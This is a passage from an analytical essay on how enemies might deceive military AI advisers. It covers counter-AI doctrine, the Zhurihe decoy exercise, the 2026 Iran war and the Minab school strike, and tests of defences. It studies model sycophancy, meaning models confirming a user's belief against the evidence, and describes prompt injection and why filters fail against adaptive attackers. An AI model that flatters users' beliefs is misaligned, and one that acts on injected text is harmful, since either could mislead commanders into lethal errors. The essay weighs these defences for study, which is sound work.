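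Waltzman and Szayna, both at the research organisation RAND, were also concerned about decision-support systems, where a deception might send troops into an ambush. They pointed out that an enemy can deceive such a system without breaking into it, by controlling what it observes. The Pentagon team that began Project Maven in 2017 had no explicit mandate to work out how to detect such deception. Waltzman and Szayna wrote three years before ChatGPT and did not discuss AI advisers that side with their users.

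Two of their RAND colleagues expected AI to favour a different kind of deception from the one at the river. In *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI would help those who hide more than those who search. The hiding side knows its own forces thoroughly and can use that knowledge to send misleading signals, while the searching side has to learn from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment until neither people nor software could work out what was happening.

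Deception of that kind increases confusion, as many of the Allies' invented threats did in 1944, whereas Fortitude South strengthened a particular belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff at the river is 70% sure of a northern attack. A planted report that seems 1.5 times as likely under a northern attack as under a southern one will raise that to 78%. A confusing deception instead weakens the effect of true reports. If a genuine sighting in the south should halve the odds on the north, the staff's confidence should drop to 54%. But if the deception makes the sighting seem equally likely whether the attack is coming in the north or the south, their confidence stays at 70%.

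The staff ends up too confident either way. But a commander who can't make sense of the reports at least knows it, so she has more reason to keep some troops in the south as a precaution than one whose adviser has just confirmed her view.

Geist and Blumenthal come closest to discussing prior beliefs when they write about software that combines data from many sensors. Such software can be no better than the assumptions its designers built into it, and wrong assumptions will mislead even a very capable AI. But these are the designers' assumptions, and they don't change with the user.

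In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a former US Army lawyer, asks who is responsible if a machine-made deception leads an army to bomb civilians. He thinks a deceiver who takes control of an enemy's weapon may become responsible for its use. He finds it much harder to treat corrupting an enemy's decision as control, partly because that might excuse the deceived army from its own duty to take precautions.

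### Counter-AI warfare and the exercise at Zhurihe

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include supplying false information and disguising vehicles so that cameras, radar and heat sensors misread them. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how models reach decisions, and attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to swamping systems with noise.

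Supplying false data is one way to get material into what a system reads, which is the second of the four links. But the doctrine, as described here, doesn't depend on what the opposing commander believes or whether the commander's AI tends to agree. The products on sale likewise suggest attacks that don't depend on either. Chinese companies advertise camouflage, generators of false radar signals and full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles. Others sell software for testing and protecting AI models, which could, according to Defense One, also teach users how to attack them.

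The Chinese army has rehearsed some of this at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. In one night exercise, the Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. Red's commander later explained that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of real units. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had picked out the fakes, and Blue had given away its own positions by shooting at them.

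Red deceived Blue's sensors, which would presumably have reported guns whatever Blue's commander believed. Red did exploit an expectation, since Blue was looking for artillery and found something that resembled it. But nothing in the published account suggests that the software adjusted its output to fit the commander's beliefs.

The exercise doesn't show that AI made Blue easier to fool, either. Armies used decoys successfully long before AI, and human analysts might have picked the same false targets. Defense One gives no figures for how often the software mistook a decoy for a gun, and the explanation of the ruse came from the winning commander.

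Chinese writers also worry about their own side. An earlier article in *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. It proposed including deception in training simulations so that officers would practise overruling bad advice. The article covers both enemy deception and a commander's reliance on a machine, but not the machine's tendency to agree with the commander.

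The newspaper has covered both deceiving an enemy's AI and the sycophancy of one's own. The published English accounts don't connect the two subjects, but Chinese planners could easily have done so in private.

### Ukraine

Defense One traces part of the Chinese interest to Ukraine, where sensors now cover so much of the battlefield that deception has become more important. New America, an American think tank that has studied deception in the war, says military and commercial sensors guide large numbers of cheap, precise weapons. An army that can't hide from these sensors has a strong reason to make the enemy misinterpret what they show.

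New America counts AI among six technologies changing how armies plan and carry out deception. It also wants democracies to get better at measuring whether their deceptions work, which was difficult in 1944 even with Ultra. But its executive summary describes no incident in which either side misled an AI adviser, let alone one that was agreeing with its user. Its lessons are about hiding from sensors and misleading them, as Red did at Zhurihe.

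### The Iran war of 2026

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has produced far more public evidence about military AI than any exercise. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force describes Palantir's Maven as the centre of the targeting effort and Anthropic's Claude as an additional "reasoning layer" within it. Iran's response to the attack, which surprised the planners, and a missile strike on a school on the first day are both relevant to the question.

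#### Whether AI reinforced the planners' assumptions

In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander who founded an AI company, blames AI for the surprise. He describes a feedback loop that strengthens with use. Planners build their assumptions into a system, and developers train it on historical data that reflects the same assumptions. The system can still produce unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, and they end up in annexes that commanders don't read. Commanders under pressure accept whatever fits doctrine because they only have to justify departing from it. Sycophancy makes this worse because the system also confirms the commander's own preferences.

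Srivatsan writes that the American and Israeli planners expected Iran to limit its retaliation. Iran instead effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, forced Qatar to stop producing liquefied gas and fired missiles at infrastructure in the Gulf states. He writes that AI tools, "aligned with commander preferences", had favoured scenarios of contained escalation and tagged the alternatives as low-confidence.

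If he is right, this would be the first known case of sycophancy distorting a war plan, but the sources he cites don't establish that it happened. He has good support for the general premise that models tend to agree with users, including 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues. For the claim about the Iran plans, he cites one commentary, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank, three weeks into the war. That is weak evidence of how classified software responded to its users. The table showing the AI's responses to commanders at each stage of the war is his own creation.

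The evidence that the AI rated a closure of the strait as unlikely is no better. His references for this claim include reports on the closure, an article about Israeli targeting in Gaza and an essay from December 2025, before the war began. The reports can show what Iran did, but the article and the essay can't show what any system had predicted about it.

Srivatsan also writes that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour, too many for people to do more than approve them. That number looks like it came from dividing the 1,000 targets US forces struck on the first day by 24 hours (41.7). If so, it is the rate of strikes, not of AI suggestions. It also doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can review targets at once and staff had chosen some of them long before the war.

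Steven Feldstein, a former American official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), explains the strategic disappointment differently. He says that the targeting systems were meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible and did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success. If nobody used AI to ask how Iran would respond, there was no flattering answer to mislead them. The planners could also have underestimated Iran without AI, as five governments underestimated their enemies in the surprises that Ben-Zvi compared.

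Srivatsan's theory remains plausible, and it resembles what Batista and Griffiths found when a chatbot chose evidence to fit people's guesses. No record is available of what the planners asked or what the software replied.

He attributes the failure to "self-inflicted blindness", not to Iranian deception, but warns that an enemy who knew how much India depended on AI could exploit the gaps in the AI's predictions by acting unlike anything in its training data. Such an enemy would benefit from a false belief without feeding the system anything to strengthen it.

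#### The school at Minab

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children, and some other counts are higher. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target when it was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, painted it bright colours and added playgrounds.

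The fuller Pentagon investigation is still unpublished, but American news organisations reported some of its findings on 19 September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's copy of a state television summary, relays them. Investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on AI. American analysts had noticed the building's new use as early as 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

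These staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as reassurance. The value of that reassurance depends on how often the system would have raised a flag:

LR of no flag = P(no flag | site still military) / P(no flag | site no longer military)

If Maven was never going to flag a change of use, the probability of silence was 1 whether or not the use had changed, so its silence was not evidence. Similarly, people in a study by Cheng and colleagues took neutral replies as approval. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, so the company and some users apparently had different ideas of what the product was checking.

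An earlier report suggests that there were warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. The two accounts may concern different software or different warnings. If CNN's sources are right, though, at least part of the failure was that people overrode the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

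It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the choice of the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, former military officials and other sources had blamed people, telling Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true, since a system that draws on an old list will recommend what is on it.

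The language model's part in the strike is even harder to establish. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know how the military had used the model. He added that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the military had kept to that principle. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he can't know whether the military kept to the principle without knowing how it used the model.

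The Pentagon has said very little. In March it told Reuters (2026) that "the incident is under investigation". In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump said the strike was not "on purpose", and a Senate committee voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel money until he released the findings, as Amnesty International USA reported. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the findings were still not public by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

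None of these accounts mentions Iranian deception. The school had its own website, appeared in business listings and was recognisable as a school in commercial satellite images from 2018. The accounts also contain no sign of sycophancy. The false belief was a label in an American database, and a system that trusted the label would have given the same answer whether or not the officer doubted it.

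Minab does show how a false belief can pass through a modern targeting process unquestioned. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that even before AI, such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Albergotti argues that better use of AI could have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new images and search the internet for a school. The investigators reportedly criticized overreliance on Maven, so his headline is too kind to the technology, but he has a point that the staff could have asked it to run such checks.

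### The cases and the four links

No public military case shows all four links. The table sets out how far the best-documented ones go.

| Case | Opponent knew the belief | Opponent's material got in | AI overstated support for the belief | People relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurihe exercise | In part: Red could assume Blue was looking for its guns | Yes, through sensors | Not shown: it took decoys for guns | Yes |
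| Plans for the Iran war | Not shown | No sign of it | Srivatsan asserts it, without direct evidence | Not shown |
| Minab | No sign of it | No sign of it | Not shown: the label was out of date | Reported, but disputed |

Zhurihe is the closest case, but it doesn't show whether a sycophantic adviser or a fooled sensor was at fault. To establish that in a real war, investigators would need the user's questions, the material the system retrieved and its answers. To show that an enemy had deliberately exploited the adviser's sycophancy, they would also need the enemy's plans. Historians eventually got both sides' records for the Normandy deception, but neither side in the Iran war has any reason to publish its records.

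The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance it has already happened somewhere, and a 10% chance that a successful operation would have become public by now. The absence of a known case then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

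## Tests of technical defences

A defence needs to break only one of the four links. Most of the technical defences that researchers have tested aim at the third, where the AI adviser presents planted material as stronger support for the staff's belief than it is. Developers can train the model to agree less readily, the staff can ask its question without stating its belief, and engineers can limit what outside text can make the system do. Data checks aim at the second link by keeping out the enemy's material. Comparing several models can catch errors that the other defences miss.

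### Training a model to agree less

Developers usually train against sycophancy by rewarding answers that stay correct when a user believes something false. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for the best way to reduce sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model (Qwen3.5-2B), and built on whatever improved its scores on several public sycophancy tests. Almost all their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

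The best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gain carried over to a larger model. In two runs for which the paper gives figures, however, the best method closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Those checks would not show whether a method also made the model ignore users who were right.

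Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for that problem in four small open models. When a model answered a question correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A good adviser would resist the suggestion and accept the evidence.

They then trained each model either only on examples of standing firm or on a mix of those and examples of accepting evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

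| Type of question | Firm only: gave in to pressure | Firm only: accepted evidence | Mixture: gave in to pressure | Mixture: accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to stand firm made it give in less often on every type of question, but made it much worse at accepting evidence on fact-checking questions. The mixture avoided that loss and kept most of the gain. On mathematics, however, the mixture made the model give in more often than before. Across the four models and four question types, at least one of the two abilities failed to improve in seven of the 16 combinations. Qwen3 8B, initially the most resistant model, gave in more often on all four question types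 after training to stand firm.

Sycophancy is hard to correct partly because yielding to pressure and accepting evidence depend on overlapping parts of the network, as Ma and colleagues found when they traced both behaviours. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a related finding that adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy also suppressed its agreement with correct users.

Older models had a similar problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. A simulated user offered the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models with conventional training against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. The paper's method, which trains a model to adapt its reasoning to its uncertainty, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%.

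A commander can lose more from this kind of training than she gains. Suppose the adviser agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, and training lowers those rates to 60% and 40% (invented numbers). The adviser now endorses a third fewer of her mistakes, so a test that counted only how often it sided with mistaken users would show an improvement. But its agreement is no more informative than before, because the likelihood ratio is still 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). Its disagreement is less informative, because that ratio has moved from 0.25 (0.1 / 0.4) to about 0.67 (0.4 / 0.6). If she starts out 70% sure, a disagreement should now lower her confidence to 61%, compared with 37% before the training.

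#### Whether the training carries over

Even a selective improvement may not carry over from a test to a headquarters. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a note on an Anthropic research team's work, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

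OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result for one form of alignment training. Researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, but the choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and as an agent.

The sycophancy results of Chen and colleagues are more encouraging, but methods carried over to new tests only when the agents had tuned them on several tests. A staff should therefore ask whether a developer's sycophancy score covers more than quiz questions.

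These studies did not include an enemy either. Ma and colleagues used fixed messages. Chen and colleagues also ran open-ended conversations of up to five turns in which another AI system created adversarial scenarios, which is closer to facing an opponent who adapts. But that system tested the model's behaviour and did not plant reports for it to find.

### Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion

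A staff can't usually retrain a commercial model, but it can add an instruction. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a simple one that told models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise affect the answer. They put contested questions to six models, with the user leaning towards yes in one version and towards no in another, and measured the effect of the lean:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes when the user leans yes) / P(yes when the user leans no)]

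A score of 0 means the user's leaning made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answered yes ten times as often when the user leaned towards yes. The instruction helped some models somewhat, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when models were most sycophantic.

Showing the models ten worked examples and then having them reason in steps worked better. One step was to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. When users sounded certain, this method cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. That means the model went from saying yes about 25 times as often when the user leaned towards yes to about 1.05 times as often.

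Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with users on these questions, and it became more contrary under the step-by-step method, scoring −0.37 with the most certain users. It said yes less than half as often when the user favoured yes as when the user favoured no. An officer would learn little from such a model's objection, since her own confidence might have caused it.

Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to the evidence while using their method. This suggests that reasoning about the opposite assumption weakens a model's response to evidence less than the training methods do, although they tested this on only one model.

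The improvement is hard to interpret for two reasons. The contested questions had no agreed answers, so a lower score doesn't show that the models became more accurate. The method also let the models write out their reasoning, whereas without it they had to answer in a single token. *Room to Reconsider* reports that the balance between sycophancy and self-correction depends on how much a model may write before answering, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the models write more.

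### Keeping the user's view out of the question

A model can't tailor its answer to a belief that isn't in its input. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) reports that Dubois and colleagues found sycophancy increased as users went from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. It also reports that first-person wording strengthened the effect.

Their own results also support using questions, though a question can still be leading. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two answers, a firm prompt to consider one of them certainly better produced a score of 1.83, compared with 0.02 when the same suggestion was put as a question. But on debate topics, Gemma 3 4B scored up to 0.32 even with questions, which means it answered yes about twice as often when the question leaned that way. These were leading questions, so an officer who merely rephrases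 her opinion as a question still leaves it in the prompt.

Neutral wording protects less well when the enemy has planted a document, because it removes only the officer's influence on the answer. In the health-question experiment, asking neutrally instead of leaning towards the falsehood raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 22 percentage points when the model had no documents, but by only about five when it had one harmful document.

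Ma and colleagues found that models corrected their mistakes 7 to 15 percentage points less often when a note was presented as the user's own claim than when the same note was presented as a reference. This is another reason to separate opinion from evidence, and an officer with real evidence would therefore do better to enter it as a document. A planted report gets the same advantage, because it already reaches the model as a document.

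An officer loses little by withholding her opinion from the system, even when that opinion is useful. She can read the system's estimate first and then adjust it herself, and she is better able than the model to tell whether she formed her view from the same reports. Withholding it takes some discipline, because her belief can also reach the system through earlier turns of the conversation or her search terms.

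The comparison behind *SWAY* could also serve as a check, since it doesn't require a known right answer. A staff could ask about the crossing once as if it expected it in the north and once as if it expected it in the south. If the assessment changed to match the wording, the staff would know not to treat it as independent support. An unchanged assessment could still be wrong because of the planted reports.

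### Limiting what outside text can make a system do

Language models have no built-in barrier between instructions and data, but David C describes several attempts to approximate one. Developers can use the training and labelling mentioned earlier, and Microsoft found that labelling makes it harder for an injection to succeed. Developers can also try to detect injected instructions, but David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can always reword them.

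Anthropic's tests support this caution, because an adaptive attacker still got past extra filters at least once in most scenarios. Training has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues reduced a small model's tendency to follow injected instructions, and the improvement carried over to an unseen test, but a benchmark doesn't test the model against a determined attacker who searches for new weaknesses.

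Since prompt injection may never disappear, David C recommends designing the system so that a successful injection can do little harm. Ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement, should restrict what the model can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A system that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers may not use. A rule like this should withstand adaptive attackers better than a filter would, because rewording an injection can't give the system a tool it doesn't have.

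This defence makes a system less useful. According to The Record, the person who devised a fix mentioned by David C acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That would be a serious loss for a military staff. Under a strict version of the rule, a system that had just read a foreign broadcast could not search classified files or ask for a drone to check the broadcast's claims, although combining sources is much of what armed forces want from a system like Maven. David C accepts that some systems can't be made safe enough this way, and says language models may then be the wrong tool.

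These limits protect actions better than assessments. If the system can only write a summary, an injected instruction can't make it send an email but may still distort the summary. A false report can mislead the adviser without containing any instructions, so even if the system separated instructions from data perfectly, it would give weight to a forged report of bridging equipment in the north. The staff also couldn't remove the outsider's words, as they could in code review, without losing the report itself.

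### Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and who has handled it. In May 2025 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on the subject, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The advice covers data from a system's development to its operation, according to *AI Data Security*, a summary by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) lists the main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and data drift. Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually comes to differ from the data its developers built it on.

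The NSA's guidance on AI data security recommends ten practices, including choosing reliable sources, controlling access, checking that data hasn't changed in storage or transit, and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions (ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists all ten). The issuer signs a file by combining its contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

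Such checks target the second link, and they should work well against an enemy who tampers with stored reports or forges reports from a friendly unit. They do much less against deception at the source, because a signature on the misleading report or reading would still be valid. In 1944, German agents under British control really did send the reports that bore their names, and at Zhurihe, Blue's sensors recorded real signals from fake guns.

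A provenance record may be more useful for showing that many reports share one origin. The Pravda network's sites mostly copy other people's material, so twenty of its articles might trace back to one ministry statement. A system with that record could count them as one source. It would also help to record when somebody last checked each entry. For the school at Minab, that date would have shown that the entry was years out of date. But officials reportedly ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence, so they could have ignored the date as well.

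Strict rules about sources would also keep out valuable information. Deserters, intercepted calls and strangers' photographs rarely come with a complete history. The Belgians who dismissed Germany's real invasion plans had good reason to wonder how the papers had reached them. The agencies present their advice as best practice, which is weaker evidence than a trial. A staff can't learn from it how many false reports these checks would catch or how many true ones they would exclude.

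### Comparing several models

The case for asking several models goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of 15 would be right 95% of the time. If all the models made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, no matter how many voted.

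Real models share more mistakes than the theorem allows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took a majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that several models making live trading decisions were all too optimistic about the market. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation to an investor who already expected prices to rise.

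*Shared Item-Level Error* puts a number on how little the extra models add. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models for rough numerical estimates and measured how strongly their errors correlated. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

effective number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

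The correlation between different models' errors was 0.591, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1 / 0.591, or about 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key could make models appear to err together, but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

Buying models from different developers may not solve the problem. In the same study, models from one family did not make clearly more similar errors than unrelated models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a staff that picked the most accurate models could end up with a less independent panel.

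These tests measured models' knowledge and judgement without giving them a user's opinion or planted documents. At the river, the models would also receive the same reports and perhaps the same leading question, so a second model's agreement would add almost no evidence, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The models may also share weaknesses to deliberate attack, as some did in the 2026 prompt-injection competition.

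Disagreement among the models is more useful than their vote. On 98.4% of the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, even though the vote was often wrong. A staff that read the dissenting assessments would be more likely to notice the attack in the south than one that only counted votes, but it would still have to work out which dissenter was right.

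## Evidence on defences in analysis and organisation

A staff that collects dissenting assessments still has to decide which is right. Intelligence services faced this problem long before AI, and they usually responded by gathering more information and watching more closely for deception. Heuer thought both would often be inadequate. Analysts tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and a deceiver can use their alertness to direct their attention, as a magician does with an audience.

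He proposed two other remedies. The first was a set of aids to reasoning. Analysts would write down several explanations, some assuming deception and some not, work out what they should expect to see under each, and ask what was missing. People are bad at noticing what is missing. Heuer cites an experiment in which researchers gave people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but left parts out of some copies. Even people who knew the field failed to notice the gaps.

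The second remedy was a counterdeception staff for questions too large for one analyst to examine from both sides. Heuer called it a form of "deception insurance". He warned that the staff should not become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate, which colleagues might learn to ignore.

### The rise and decline of American counterdeception

The United States has built up counterdeception expertise twice and let it decline both times. Bruce (2020) describes both periods in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*. He worked on counterdeception during both, so he knows the history well but isn't neutral about it.

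In 1982 the CIA set up a group of fewer than ten analysts, which came to study foreign deception. William Casey, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1987, was passionate about the subject, and President Reagan's White House and a Senate committee were demanding action. In 1984 the group held a conference where about 75 officials and experts argued over whether the Soviet Union had ever attempted strategic deception against the United States. Few, if any, changed their minds. A seven-day training course began in 1985.

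The course's best-known discovery came in March 1990, when a graduate found that the Libyans had staged a fire at their chemical weapons plant at Rabta. American intelligence had reported the fire, which seemed to have put the plant out of action. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to the scene, while the plant went on working.

By then the CIA had broken up the group, and it later dropped the course too. James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared this to a navy that doesn't teach its sailors to swim. He revived the work, and the second effort grew larger than the first. A new committee coordinated the agencies, a 1998 study assessed foreign countries' ability to deceive them, and a graduate programme trained more than 750 people between 2002 and 2015. But apart from the teaching, the work was declining by the early 2000s.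 Bruce calls it "near comatose" within a year or two of the 2002 misjudgement of Iraq's weapons.

He gives three reasons. The work didn't fit anywhere on the organisation chart, funding went to more immediate threats, and managers came to believe that every analyst should be a deception analyst, which left few specialists. His account also suggests a fourth reason, which is that anyone who uncovers a successful deception also uncovers a colleague's mistake. The Rabta discovery was controversial for that reason. Staff who found that an enemy had misled their AI adviser would likewise have to admit how much they had relied on it.

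The history shows that these units needed powerful patrons to survive. It contains much less evidence of how well they worked. Bruce gives figures for courses, graduates and awards, but not for how many deceptions the units caught or how often they wrongly suspected one.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The analyst who exposed the Rabta fire used a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list rival explanations and look for evidence against each. Suppose the staff at the river has four reports and two explanations to compare. The invented percentages show how likely each report would be under each explanation.

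| Report | Attack in the north | Attack in the south, with a feint in the north | Likelihood ratio for the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns and lorries gather in the north | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| The enemy cancels leave along the whole river | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| An agent says the attack will come in the north | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Engineers measure the southern bank at night | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

An officer looking for signs of a northern attack could find them in the first three reports. But the first two are equally likely under both explanations, so they have no value in choosing between them, however alarming they look. If the reports are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is

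1 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

which should lower the staff's confidence in a northern attack from 70% to 47%.

Much of the benefit comes from including the feint. If the staff had compared a northern attack with a southern one without deception, it might have given the guns and lorries a 10% chance of appearing in the north if the attack were in the south. Their likelihood ratio would then have been 8 instead of 1, and the enemy's display would have looked like strong evidence of a northern attack.

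The official procedure is cruder than this arithmetic. Analysts mark each report as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. The only clear inconsistency is between the engineers' report and an attack in the north, so the procedure would point to the south, no matter how good the staff's original reasons were for expecting the north. But a staff that was justifiably 90% sure of a northern attack at the start should still be 77% sure after reading all four reports.

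#### What the trials found

For *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) recruited 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation and trained a randomly chosen half in the method. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had each tribe's share of the population, 12 pieces of information about the man, and the probability that each piece would be true of a member of each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46% probability of being correct.

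| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how well each item distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 4% | 44% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

(The last two figures for untrained analysts cover only the nine and 16 people whose working the researchers could check.)

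The training made analysts think more about which evidence was useful, but it didn't lead significantly more of them to the right answer. With so few people, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to choose between explanations using only the evidence inconsistent with them, so the trial tested the method as analysts use it after half a day's training.

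Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, used probabilities from the same analysts, so their paper isn't independent evidence. They also found that the method failed to improve accuracy. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the typical error by 61%. As with a panel of AI models, averaging would help less at the river, where everyone may have read the same planted reports.

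Other trials give a similar picture:

- Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. The study had just 24 participants.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose what further evidence to seek. Students who had learned the method and students who had only read about biases both preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Their ratings of his guilt didn't differ either.
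- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used sources of varying reliability, which is closer to intelligence work. Among their 227 participants, those using the method gave no more coherent probabilities than those using none.

Another British experiment tested the version of the method that the Cabinet Office taught to the intelligence services, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, but the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The possibility of deception influenced participants' judgements of credibility more than any other factor.

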